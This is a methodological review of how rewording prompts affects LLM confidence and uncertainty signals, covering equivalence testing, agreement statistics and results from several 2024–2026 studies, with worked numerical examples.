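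### Checking that the prompts mean the same

Paraphrasing a question can change its emphasis or add information. "When did the Suez Canal finally open?" asks about the same event as "When did the Suez Canal open?", but "finally" suggests a delay and perhaps a later date. "Did the Suez Canal open in 1869?" supplies a candidate answer.

*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (Liu, 2026) studies models that label text for social scientists. One task was to sort questions by the type of answer they call for, and Liu wrote 20 prompts for it and treated them as equivalent. GPT-4o mini was right 81% of the time when the prompt told it to examine the meaning of the question and identify the type of answer, but only 55% of the time when the prompt asked what kind of answer someone asking the question would expect. The difference matters to anyone who might have written either prompt, but the model may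 not be at fault, because the second wording shifts attention from the question to the person asking it. Liu also notes that prompts written by one person probably vary less than prompts written by many researchers would.

Changing a single word can change the task. Lin reports that GPT-4's accuracy on a test of reasoning about false beliefs fell from 97.5% to 0% when an object was placed "on" a box instead of "in" it. An object on a box is in plain view, which changes what the people in the story can know. The drop therefore shows that GPT-4 failed to respond to a change in meaning, and it shouldn't be counted as excessive sensitivity to wording.

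Human reviewers do not settle the matter. For *Which Prompting Technique Should I Use?* (2025), a study of prompts for software engineering, pairs of researchers independently checked whether variations of a prompt kept its meaning. Their average Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.45. They discarded every variation on which a pair disagreed and generated another, which is sensible, but a different pair might have approved a different set. (Kappa can also be low when nearly all the variations are acceptable, so the value is not a rate of disagreement.)

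An automated check can require each version to entail the other. Wang and colleagues filtered paraphrases this way, though they did not verify every item. Entailment is a relation between statements, so the result is hard to interpret when the two versions are questions. The check would also probably miss the effect of "finally". If one language model writes the paraphrases and a similar one checks them, both may miss the same errors.

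Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2026), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, vary the distance from the original prompt instead of trying to certify each paraphrase. They run a separate paraphrasing model at 25 temperatures from 0.1 to 5.0 and generate ten paraphrases at each. Low temperatures give close rewordings, while high ones give text that may drift in meaning or become garbled. Labels that change only among the garbled prompts probably do so because the instructions are bad, but if labels already change among the close rewordings, the procedure is fragile. Temperature is only a rough guide to closeness, so someone has to read the prompts. Barrie and colleagues recommend documenting any edits and publishing the final list. They also point out that automatic paraphrasing leaves researchers less freedom to pick favorable rewordings.

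### Holding the answer fixed or generating it again

If rewording the Suez question changes the model's answer from 1869 to 1859, the two confidence scores refer to different claims, so a change in confidence may be correct.

The researcher can test the signal alone by holding the answer fixed. For verbalized confidence and P(True), every prompt shows the answer 1869 and only the words around it vary. For token-probability confidence, the researcher supplies the tokens of "1869" after each prompt and reads their probabilities, whether or not the model would have chosen them. Any change in the signal then comes from the scoring, not from a change of answer. However, in ordinary use the model also produces the answer, and it may judge a supplied answer differently from its own.

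Generating a new answer under each prompt tests the system that people use but complicates the analysis. If a model answers "yes" with 70% confidence under one prompt and "no" with 60% under another, its confidence has fallen by only 10 points, but the probability of "yes" has fallen from 70% to 40%. For yes/no questions, it is therefore better to track the probability of the same claim across all prompts.

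For open questions, the researcher can report separately on those whose answer stayed the same after rewording. This subset is unrepresentative because it is likely to contain the answers the model was most confident in. The signal may therefore look more stable on it than it is in general.

Semantic entropy is calculated from several sampled answers, so there is no single answer to hold fixed when the prompt changes. If seven samples give 1869 and three give 1859 under one prompt, and the counts are reversed under another, the entropy is the same even though the model's most common answer has changed. Researchers should therefore record the sampled answers as well as the scores so that they can detect such changes.

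### Setting a tolerance in advance

How much movement is acceptable depends on how the score is used. Suppose a system sends answers with less than 65% confidence to a person. If nearly all scores are above 80 or below 50, a movement of 10 points rarely matters, but if most are between 60 and 70, even 3 points may be too much. The researcher has to choose the limit before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to call almost any change small. Lin likewise asks researchers to decide in advance when to stop collecting data and how to handle multiple comparisons. A researcher who tests 20 rewordings, each at the 5% level, should expect about one false alarm even if wording has no effect.

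A common mistake is to find no significant difference between two prompts and conclude that the signal is invariant. In a small study, this result is likely even when the prompts do differ. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. If δ is the mean change and Δ the tolerance, the null hypothesis is that the change is too large:

|δ| ≥ Δ.

The researcher can claim equivalence only by rejecting the null hypothesis that the perturbation's effect, δ, is at least as large as the margin Δ in either direction. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one against −Δ and one against +Δ. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval for δ lies entirely between −Δ and Δ.

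Suppose the tolerance is 5 points, the mean change between prompts is 1.5 points, and the changes have a standard deviation of 12 points across questions. With 16 questions, the 90% confidence interval for the mean change is −3.8 to 6.8. This interval includes zero and extends beyond 5, so the study shows neither a difference nor equivalence. With 100 questions, the interval is −0.5 to 3.5, which is within the tolerance, so the prompts are equivalent on average.

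That result is still weak because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If the changes follow a normal distribution, about two thirds of the questions moved by more than 5 points. A system that acts on one answer at a time needs a tolerance for individual questions, for example that at least 95% of them stay within 5 points. To support that claim at the 5% level, a researcher needs at least 59 randomly chosen questions, all within the limit, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

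### Measuring the change

Several statistics can summarize the movement, and each has its own weakness.

| Statistic | What it captures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change | The worst case for a question | Grows with the number of prompts |
| Standard deviation across prompts | The typical movement | Can hide one very bad prompt |
| Rank correlation | Changes in the order of the questions | Ignores a shift in all scores |
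| Distance between distributions | Any change in the pattern of repeated scores or answers | Needs many runs, and some distances ignore the size of a change |
| Agreement coefficient | Changes in labels | Depends on how common each label is |

The largest change in score tends to grow with the number of prompts tested, even if wording has no effect. If repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, random variation alone produces an expected gap between the highest and lowest score of 4.5 points for two prompts, 12 for ten and 15 for twenty. A fair test therefore compares the gap across ten prompts with the gap across ten runs of one prompt.

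Some uncertainty signals are labels, such as "low", "medium" and "high". For labels, Liu's Inter-Prompt Reliability framework uses the pairwise agreement rate, which is the share of items that get the same label under two prompts. Twenty prompts form 190 pairs, and Liu reports the mean and standard deviation of the agreement rates across these pairs.

A small standard deviation in agreement rates means that most pairs of prompts disagree about equally often, not that they rarely disagree. In another of Liu's tasks, two models rated 1,200 political claims on a six-step scale of truth, and only about 30% of the ratings were correct. The agreement rates ranged from 0.46 to 0.71, so pairs of prompts disagreed on 29% to 54% of the claims. The standard deviations were 0.051 and 0.063. Liu describes this as "stubborn consistency", meaning that the models were wrong but stable. Models can be wrong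 in the same way under every prompt, but these results don't show that. Agreement looks much better when Liu gives partial credit for close ratings, but random ratings would already score 0.61 by that measure if all six ratings were equally common.

Barrie and colleagues use Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

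The correction for chance can turn high agreement into an alpha near zero. Suppose two prompts each label 95 of 100 answers "high confidence" and 5 "low", but no answer is labeled "low" by both. They agree on 90% of the answers, yet alpha is about −0.05, because two prompts that assigned labels at random in the same proportions would agree about as often. A version of alpha for numerical scores uses squared differences and depends on how much the scores vary across questions, much as the ICC does.

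### Comparing the change with repetition

A difference in output between two prompts is evidence of a wording effect only if it is larger than the difference between two runs of the same prompt. Barrie and colleagues' method, Prompt Stability Scoring, therefore calculates alpha across repeated runs of one prompt and again across paraphrases. They applied it to twelve labeling tasks, mainly with GPT-3.5, now an old model. Agreement was high on most tasks over 30 runs of the same prompt, but on several of them it fell below 0.8, which they treat as a reference point rather than a pass mark, even with close paraphrases.

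Some apparent wording effects came from outputs in the wrong format. When the model sorted survey answers by the political issue they mentioned, its labels were stable across runs but varied across paraphrases. After Barrie and colleagues removed outputs that did not follow the required format, agreement was high across both runs and paraphrases. The same filter barely raised agreement when the model had to predict votes from profiles without political information, so the instability there came from the task itself. A test of verbalized confidence needs a similar check, because a program that expects a percentage may read "0.9" as less than 1%. The researcher should also report how many outputs the filter removed, since users would encounter those failures.

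Repetition can also serve as the null hypothesis of a formal test. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024), in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*, introduced distribution-based perturbation analysis, which has four steps:

1. Sample k outputs from the original prompt and k from the changed one.
2. Convert each output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure the similarity of every pair. Pairs from the original prompt form the null distribution P₀, and pairs with one output from each prompt form P₁.
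3. Calculate the distance between P₀ and P₁. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, ½KL(P₀‖M) + ½KL(P₁‖M), where M is the average of the two distributions and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
4. Shuffle the similarities between the two groups many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the observed one.

The method doesn't require knowing the correct answers or having access to the model's internals. It compares meanings, so "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" count as nearly the same output. Rauba and colleagues, for example, put role instructions such as "Act as..." before a question. Relevant medical roles left the outputs much the same, but a more diverse set of roles changed them significantly.

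For uncertainty signals, a researcher could compare repeated scores instead of texts. The Jensen–Shannon divergence would be a poor measure of the size of a change, because it ignores how far apart two scores are. If a model always states 95% under one prompt and 94% under another, the divergence is at its maximum, ln 2, the same as if the second score were 10%. The p-value does not measure size either, since with enough samples even a tiny change becomes significant. The shuffling step is also weak because ten outputs give 45 pairs within the original prompt, and pairs that share an output are not independent. Shuffling the outputs and recalculating the similarities would be safer. A later paper on the method, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025), lists it as free of assumptions, but the 2024 version assumes that the similarities are exchangeable.

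A perturbation test needs a baseline because sampling alone can change uncertainty scores. Wang and colleagues made edits that were mostly meant to increase uncertainty, such as blurring an image or deleting words from a question, and measured how often the uncertainty score rose. To estimate how often it would rise without an edit, they split the ten sampled answers to each unedited question into two halves and compared the scores. The second half had the higher score in 45% to 48% of cases, depending on the model. This baseline can be below 50% because tied scores count as no rise.

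Three signals based on disagreement between sampled answers were tested on four models and several datasets. Of the 328 combinations of edit, model and dataset, 194 (59%) exceeded the baseline.

| Type of edit | Combinations above the split-half baseline | Above a ten-answer baseline in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 117 of 168 | 95 of 168 |
| Question text | 61 of 120 | 51 of 120 |
| Fit between question and image | 16 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
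| All | 194 of 328 | 153 of 328 |

The split-half baseline used five answers per score, but the scores under test used ten, so Wang and colleagues drew a second set of ten answers to the unedited questions. Either 184 or 187 combinations exceeded this baseline, depending on which set served as the starting point, and only 153 did so in both cases. More than half of the combinations failed the stricter comparison, even though the edits were supposed to raise uncertainty.

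Rank correlations also need a baseline, which comes from repeating the sampling with unchanged prompts. When Wang and colleagues did this, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was as low as 0.52 for one signal on Gemini 3.8 Flash. A similar correlation between scores from two different wordings would therefore not be evidence that wording matters.

The test also included small edits that should not affect the answer, such as cropping the image slightly or paraphrasing the question. The share of rising scores stayed within 0.02 of the baseline on all four models. This is encouraging but doesn't establish invariance, because the share records only the direction of each change. A rewording that raised half the scores by 20 points and lowered the other half by 20 would also give a share of about 0.5. Averaging over edits can also hide differences between them. On Gemma 4 12B, the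 share was 0.50 for the image edits and 0.56 for the question edits.

### When invariance and the ICC disagree

A signal can pass a test of invariance and have a very low ICC. Suppose a model gives these confidence levels:

| Question | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 98 | 96 | 97 | 97 |
| Q2 | 95 | 97 | 96 | 96 |
| Q3 | 97 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Q4 | 94 | 95 | 96 | 95 |
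| Mean | 96 | 96 | 96 | 96 |

No question moves by more than 2 points, so the signal easily meets a tolerance of 5. But the question means differ by at most 2 points as well. MSQ is 2 and MSE is 1.33, which gives

ICC(3,1) = (2 − 1.33) / (2 + 2 × 1.33) = 0.14.

The first worked table in the previous section gives the opposite result, because its scores move by up to 24 points while the questions keep their order.

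| Statistic | First worked table | Table above |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change for any question | 24 | 2 |
| Standard deviation across prompts | 10.2 | 1.0 |
| Mean rank correlation between prompts | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| ICC(3,1) | 0.97 | 0.14 |

Both checks are correct, but a tolerance compares the movement with a fixed number of points, while the ICC compares it with the differences between questions. With the scores in the new table, a system that accepts every answer with at least 90% confidence makes the same decisions under every prompt. A system that sends the least confident answer to a person sends Q4 under prompts A and B, but Q3 under prompt C.

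### Edits that should change the score

A signal that never changes passes every invariance test, so a perturbation test also needs a positive control, which is a set of perturbations that change the meaning and should therefore change a useful signal. The researcher might remove the passage that contains the answer, add evidence against the answer or make the question ambiguous. The researcher should also predict whether the signal will rise or fall. The P(True) scores that were higher for poor photographs than for clear ones fail this kind of control because they differed in the wrong direction.

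The edits in a positive control need checking as much as the paraphrases do. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make questions about an image ambiguous, and the uncertainty signals hardly changed. No human had checked the rewrites, so they may have created little ambiguity. In a stricter version, Wang and colleagues used computer-generated scenes with complete object lists and edited the questions so that several objects fitted the description. On the two models they tested, the share of uncertainty scores that rose was 0.28 higher after these edits than after an edit that preserved the answer.

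An uncertainty measure can also respond to a positive control because of a difference in answer length. On Gemma 4 12B, answer length alone separated poor photographs from clear ones with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy. The model refused to answer 71% of the questions about poor photographs and 3% of those about clear ones, and refusals differ in length from ordinary answers. After Wang and colleagues controlled for length, the best of four sampling-based signals reached an AUROC of 0.67.

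A score may also change after an edit without showing which answers the edit made wrong. Wang and colleagues took questions that the models had first answered correctly and used the change in score to separate answers that became wrong from those that stayed right. The median AUROC was 0.60, compared with 0.69 for the score after the edit alone, so the change in a score can predict errors less well than the score itself.

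## Experiments that reword the prompt and record the change in confidence

*Calibration Is Not Enough*, by Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, tests ten uncertainty signals on 11 language models. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions from each of four datasets: Natural Questions, SciQ, TriviaQA and PopQA. The questions stayed the same, but the accompanying instruction was worded in ten ways, such as "Answer the question as short as possible" and "Provide an answer with minimal words for the question". The models always chose the most probable token, so random sampling could not explain a difference between two prompts.

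The models were GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B, three sizes each of Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2, and two small reasoning models from the Ministral 3 family. Most date from 2024. Outsiders have only limited access to GPT-4o's token probabilities and none to its internal states, so only five of the ten signals could be computed for it.

### Robustness, stability and sensitivity

Let f(y, x, t) be the score for answer y to question x under prompt t. Xia and colleagues call a signal robust if, for any two prompts t and t′ with the same meaning,

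|f(y, x, t) − f(y, x, t′)| ≤ ε,

where ε is a tolerance. To measure robustness, they have the model answer again under every instruction, and they keep only the instructions that lead to the same answer in meaning as a default instruction does. They then take the standard deviation (SD) of the remaining scores, which all lie between 0 and 1:

robustness = 1 − (SD across instructions, averaged over questions).

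Stability uses the same formula but compares scores across answers instead of across prompts. The model samples ten answers to one prompt at a temperature of 0.7, GPT-4o groups them by meaning, and the formula uses the SD of the scores in the largest group.

Sensitivity measures how much more a score changes between meanings than within one. If D(A, B) is the average absolute difference between a score in group A and a score in group B, then

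sensitivity = average over questions of |D(largest, smallest) − D(largest, largest)|.

Measuring robustness only on prompts whose answers match the default's excludes many prompts. On average, 88% of the instructions remained on TriviaQA, 86% on SciQ, 70% on Natural Questions and 64% on PopQA. These shares include the default instruction, which always matches itself. Without it, about 40% of the alternative instructions on PopQA led to a different answer, even though they asked for the same thing. If every alternative instruction changes the answer to a question, that question counts as perfectly robust under the formula, because only one score remains and its SD is zero.

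### A simulated signal that ignores the answer

Xia and colleagues used a simulation to show why they wanted measures beyond calibration and discrimination. They created 100,000 artificial questions with ten answers each. Every question had a difficulty d, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and each of its answers was correct with probability 1 − d. They then scored the answers with four artificial signals.

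| Signal | Score it gives | Calibration error | AUROC | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Difficulty only | 1 − d for every answer | 0.01 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | 1 with probability 1 − d, otherwise 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Fixed | 0.5 for everything | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The difficulty-only signal takes no account of the answer, yet it has almost no calibration error and an AUROC of 0.83. The AUROC follows from the set-up, because correct answers come disproportionately from easy questions. If s = 1 − d is the score, its density is 2s among correct answers and 2(1 − s) among incorrect ones. The chance that an incorrect answer scores below s is then 2s − s², so

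AUROC = ∫₀¹ 2s(2s − s²) ds = 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6 ≈ 0.83.

All ten answers to a single question get the same score, so the AUROC within that question is 0.5. A high AUROC on a mixed set of questions is therefore no evidence that a signal separates correct from incorrect answers to the same question.

Scores between 0 and 1 cannot have an SD above 0.5, so stability and robustness cannot fall below 0.5. The random signal, which draws zeros and ones by chance, still has a stability of 0.72, so a real signal's 0.90 is less impressive than it looks.

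### Results for the ten signals

The results below are for SciQ, a set of science questions, averaged over the models.

| Signal | Calculated from | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | The confidence the model states | 0.64 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| P(IK) | A probe on the last token of the question | 0.68 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| SAPLMA | A probe on the last token of the answer | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
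| P(True) | The probability of "True" when the model judges its answer | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Sequence likelihood | The average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| Platt scaling | Sequence likelihood, rescaled to fit observed accuracy | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| Boosted probability | Token probabilities, adjusted for dominant tokens | 0.73 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
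| Calib1 | A separate classifier that receives the question and answer | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Attention score | A statistic of the attention in one layer | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Hidden score | A statistic of the hidden states in one layer | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.04 |

Seven of the ten signals have a robustness of at least 0.98, and all seven have a sensitivity of 0.07 or less. The other three (SAPLMA, P(True) and sequence likelihood) change more when the instruction changes, but they also change more when the answer is different. SAPLMA is the least robust signal and has the highest AUROC. Across all signals, models and datasets, robustness had a rank correlation of −0.33 with AUROC and −0.47 with sensitivity. Selecting signals for robustness alone would therefore tend to favor those that are worse at finding errors.

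P(IK) always has a sensitivity of zero because the probe produces its score before there is an answer. Of the real signals, it is the closest to the difficulty-only signal in the simulation. It still came first when Xia and colleagues averaged each signal's rankings over all their measures, which is a reason to distrust such an average.

When a model verbalizes its confidence, its answer is already in the context, yet the stated level barely depends on that answer. The average sensitivity of verbalized confidence over the four datasets was 0.084 when two answers to a question differed in meaning but were both correct or both incorrect, and 0.089 when one was correct and the other was not. For P(True), the corresponding values were 0.231 and 0.347. On PopQA, where the models were much less accurate, verbalized confidence had a robustness of 0.98 and a calibration error of 0.61.

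High sensitivity isn't necessarily good either, because the formula ignores the direction of the change. In an example from Xia and colleagues, the question is which type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle. Llama 3.3 70B stated a confidence of 1.00 in "Convex", which is wrong, and 0.00 in both "Concave lens" and "Concave", which are right. Stability and sensitivity were both 1.00, the best possible values. On the same question, SAPLMA gave 0.07 for "Concave lens" and 1.00 for "Concave". The probe takes its input from the last token, and these two answers end in different words.

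Larger models did slightly better on all three measures, though the trend was uneven across signals. Instruction-tuned and reasoning models gave similar results. On GPT-4o, verbalized confidence had a robustness of 0.96 and a sensitivity of 0.11 over the four datasets.

### What the robustness score can show

If all the scores for a question lie within ε of one another, their SD is at most ε/2. A signal that meets a tolerance of 0.05 on every question must therefore have a robustness of at least 0.975. The reverse does not hold, because robustness is an average over questions. A robustness of 0.986 could mean that every question's scores have an SD of 1.4 points on a 0–100 scale, or that the scores stay constant for 97.2% of questions and flip between 0 and 100 for the other 2.8%.

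Mistral Large answered a TriviaQA question with "titanium" under all ten instructions, but it stated a confidence of 1.00 under five of them and 0.00 under the other five. The robustness for that question is 0.50, the lowest possible value. An average robustness of 0.99 across questions would not reveal this variation, which matters in a system that acts on one answer at a time.

The robustness score also rises when a signal's values are closer together. Replacing every confidence score c with 0.9 + 0.1c would shrink each SD to a tenth of its size and raise SAPLMA's robustness on SciQ from 0.89 to 0.989, although the new scores would contain the same information. The AUROC would not change, because the order of the answers would be the same. The ICC would not change either, because the variance between questions and the variance within them would both shrink by a factor of 100.

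Platt scaling has a similar effect on real data. It passes the sequence likelihood through an S-shaped curve with two fitted parameters, which pulls the scores closer together without changing their order. On SciQ, robustness rises from 0.94 to 0.99 and sensitivity drops from 0.17 to 0.04, while the AUROC stays at 0.68.

Converting the robustness score into an ICC requires knowing how much the scores differ between questions. Suppose robustness is 0.99 and every question has an SD of 0.01 across instructions. The agreement ICC is about 0.99 if the questions' stable scores have an SD of 0.10, but only about 0.5 if they have an SD of 0.01. This matters most for verbalized confidence, because models tend to state the same few high values for nearly everything.

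Xia and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They studied only English questions with short factual answers, and they used mild rewordings because stronger ones are hard to write without changing the meaning. They also relied on GPT-4o to group equivalent answers. In a check on 200 examples, two people approved 97.5% and 96.5% of its groupings, and GPT-5.5 approved 90.5%.

The study also excludes signals that depend on sampling several answers, such as semantic entropy. Xia and colleagues explain that their measures already compare several answers and so can't be combined with these signals. That is a good reason to exclude them from the stability and sensitivity tests, which compare scores for individual answers. It is a weaker reason to exclude them from the robustness test, because a researcher could sample a new batch of answers under each instruction and compare the entropies, though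 this would take ten times as much computation.

### Rewording the confidence question

The ten instructions in the main experiment change how the model is told to answer. For verbalized confidence, the model is then asked in a separate, fixed prompt how likely its answer is to be correct. If the answer also stays the same, the model receives nearly identical text at this second step, so it is not surprising that the confidence hardly moves.

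In an appendix, Xia and colleagues therefore varied the confidence question instead. Three of their seven versions asked for a probability on different scales (0 to 1, 0% to 100% and 0 to 10). Two replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty". The last two offered 13 phrases from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain", one as a plain list and the other as multiple choice.

The average robustness of verbalized confidence was 0.986 when the answer instruction changed and 0.913 when the confidence question changed. Subtracting each value from 1 gives the average SD, here in points on a scale of 0 to 100.

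| Dataset | SD when the answer instruction changes | SD when the confidence question changes |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| TriviaQA | 1.5 | 7.9 |
| Natural Questions | 1.5 | 9.3 |
| PopQA | 1.6 | 10.5 |
| Average | 1.4 | 8.7 |

The scores move about six times as much when the confidence question changes. Whether verbalized confidence appears robust to rewording therefore depends heavily on which part of the prompt the researcher rewords.

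Some of the 8.7 points may come from converting phrases to numbers. The values came from a survey of how people understand the phrases, and "Almost Certain" became 0.95. A model that states 1.00 under one prompt and picks the strongest phrase under another therefore appears to have changed its confidence by 5 points. The "certainty" prompt may also be a problem, because the paper describes it as asking for a number between 0 and 1, but the printed wording asks for one between 0 and 10. Scores from the numerical prompts correlated better with one another than with scores from the phrases. Models with up to 32 billion parameters had the most trouble, especially with the multiple-choice version.

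Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, found that the confidence question can also change how strongly a model reacts to a different answer. They were looking for the parts of a network that produce high stated confidence in wrong answers. A model answered a question and then stated its confidence from 0 to 99. They replaced its wrong answer in the conversation with the correct one and measured the change in the model's preference for high numbers over low ones. They calculated this preference as the average logit (a token's raw score before conversion to a probability) of six numbers from 70 to 99, minus the average logit of six numbers from 0 to 30. As a control, they repeated the procedure with three other confidence questions, using Qwen2.5-3B on PopQA.

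| Confidence question | Average change in the preference for high numbers | Top ten components shared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | −7.07 | 10 |
| "How certain are you that it is correct?" | −10.63 | 8 |
| "On a scale from 0 to 100, how sure are you?" | −3.75 | 7 |
| "How likely is it that your answer is accurate?" | −3.35 | 6 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasize that many of the same components appear each time. The change in the preference is more important for measuring confidence, and it is three times as large under one wording as under another. Some of that difference may be noise. The original prompt gives −8.50 in another of their tests with the same model and dataset, so a gap of one or two logits may have nothing to do with wording. The evidence also comes from one small model and is in logits, not points of stated confidence.

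The other test is relevant to studies that hold the answer fixed. Zhao and colleagues replaced the model's wrong answer with the correct answer, a synonym of it, a plausible wrong answer or an unrelated phrase. For example, when the model had answered "architect" to a question about a man's occupation, the replacements were "politician", "political leader", "priest" and "board game". Across questions, the model's preference for high confidence fell by an average of 8.50, 8.24, 7.71 and 8.68 respectively. Because the drop was about the same whatever the replacement, they conclude that the model is confident in what it said, regardless of whether it is true. They had selected questions on which the correct answer sharply lowered the model's confidence, so the size of the drop does not apply to questions in general. Even so, the test supports the concern that a model may judge a supplied answer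 differently from its own.

### Changing the scale

Newer models also state only a few different confidence levels. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen3 models on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. When they asked for a whole number from 0 to 100, the three most common values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of each model's responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated exactly 100 for 68.4% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 stated 95 for 42.1% and was right on 85% of those. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values.

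Verbalized confidence can easily pass an invariance test when the scores vary so little. For GPT-5.2, the middle 90% of scores covered only about 12 points of the scale on average. If rewording the confidence question moved these scores as much as it moved those of the older models (an SD of 8.7 points), the movement would be comparable in size to the differences between questions. Nobody has shown that rewording affects GPT-5.2 this much, but because the range is narrow, even a small effect could change how questions rank by confidence.

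Dai and Wang tested whether models adapt to a different confidence scale by raising the scale's lower end. In one version, the prompt defined 60 as no confidence and 100 as absolute certainty. A model that would have given 90 on the usual scale from 0 to 100 should then give 96, because both are nine tenths of the way up. The models instead kept giving scores near the top without spreading them over the new range. Raising the lower end from 0 to 60 increased GPT-5.2's calibration error from 0.08 to 0.16 and also worsened the calibration of the other five models.

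Unusual ranges had similar effects. On a scale from 3 to 38, only 7 of the 36 permitted values are multiples of five, but between 58% and 68% of responses were multiples of five. The share of responses well outside the permitted range was between 8.6% (GPT-5.2) and 21.2% (the smaller Qwen3 model). The most likely explanation is that the models tend to write round numbers. In both open models that Dai and Wang examined, multiples of five accounted for over 92% of the probability among the top five tokens on the usual scale.

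Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20. All six models had a lower calibration error on it than on the 0–100 scale; GPT-5.2's fell from 0.08 to 0.05. Their main measure, metacognitive efficiency, comes from signal detection theory and should be 1 if stated confidence uses all the information the model has about its own correctness. It rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

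Gains of this size call for caution. The measure counts a score as high confidence if it exceeds a fixed cut-off of 0.90 or 0.95 after rescaling. On a scale from 0 to 5, only a 5 exceeds the cut-off, which might explain part of the poor result for that scale. AUROC needs no cut-off and would allow a fairer comparison between scales. Some of the reported figures are also inconsistent. The smaller Qwen3 model's accuracy is 0.72, 0.62 and 0.58 on the three datasets, but its average is given as 0.68. GPT-5.2's accuracy of 78% on the school mathematics problems is surprisingly low for such a model, which may point to a problem with the prompts or the scoring.

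A small test of wording accompanied the scale experiments. Telling GPT-5.2 to act as a calibrated forecaster changed its metacognitive efficiency from 0.94 to 0.93, and reversing the meaning of the two ends of the scale changed it to 0.91. The advantage of the 0–20 scale was 0.03 each time. Metacognitive efficiency measures how well confidence separates correct from incorrect answers over a whole dataset, so these results do not show how much the confidence score for any one question changed.

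### Confidence in words

A model can also express doubt through phrases such as "I think" or "it is likely that", which researchers call epistemic markers. To serve as a signal of uncertainty, a marker should indicate about the same level of confidence wherever the model uses it. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) defines a marker's confidence as the share of answers containing it that are correct, and reports that this share varies considerably between datasets, rising and falling with the model's overall accuracy. This finding does not settle whether the markers track the model's own uncertainty.

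In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, use uncertainty markers consistently across 11 datasets. For each sentence in an answer, they sampled further answers to the same question and calculated the share that did not contradict the sentence. A marker's internal confidence is the average of these shares over all sentences containing it. A model that uses "perhaps" more confidently than people do still counts as consistent if it always does so. The experiment changes the task but keeps the wording of the request the same, so it is a harder test than paraphrasing.

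| Model | Error within a dataset | Error across datasets | Spread between markers | Rank correlation across datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

The errors measure how well a marker's average internal confidence in one set of questions predicts the internal confidence of individual sentences in another. For GPT-5, the prediction was off by 0.11 when both sets came from the same dataset and by 0.26 when they came from different ones. The error was larger across datasets for all 13 models. The level of confidence that "probably" indicates in a model's answers to trivia questions may therefore not be the same in its answers to medical ones.

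Gemini 3.1 Pro has the smallest error across datasets but also the lowest rank correlation, because its markers all indicate nearly the same confidence. Their spread, the standard deviation of the markers' internal confidence divided by the mean, is 0.08. Predictions are therefore close whichever marker the model uses, but the order of the markers changes easily. The robustness score has the same weakness when scores are close together.

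In most of these models, the difference between hedging and not hedging is more consistent across datasets than the difference between one hedge and another. Liu and Cohan counted the absence of any marker as one of the markers, and with it included, the rank correlation between datasets was 0.68 or more for most models. Without it, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it hardly changed for Qwen3-1.7B.

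### Ordinary and worst-case rewording

Someone who deliberately looks for a harmful wording can change the confidence score much more than the rewordings described so far, which were not chosen for their effect on it. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) reports that such alterations lowered average stated confidence by up to 30% and, in the worst case, changed the model's answer on every question it had originally answered correctly. The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, with further checks on Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o, all of which are now old.

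These figures are maxima over many combinations of model, dataset and type of alteration, and each alteration was selected because it lowered confidence. They can't be compared directly with the 1.4 and 8.7 points from Xia and colleagues' rewordings, which are average SDs and include movement in both directions. Some alterations go beyond paraphrase and may have changed the question's meaning. Where the answer changed too, lower confidence could have been appropriate.

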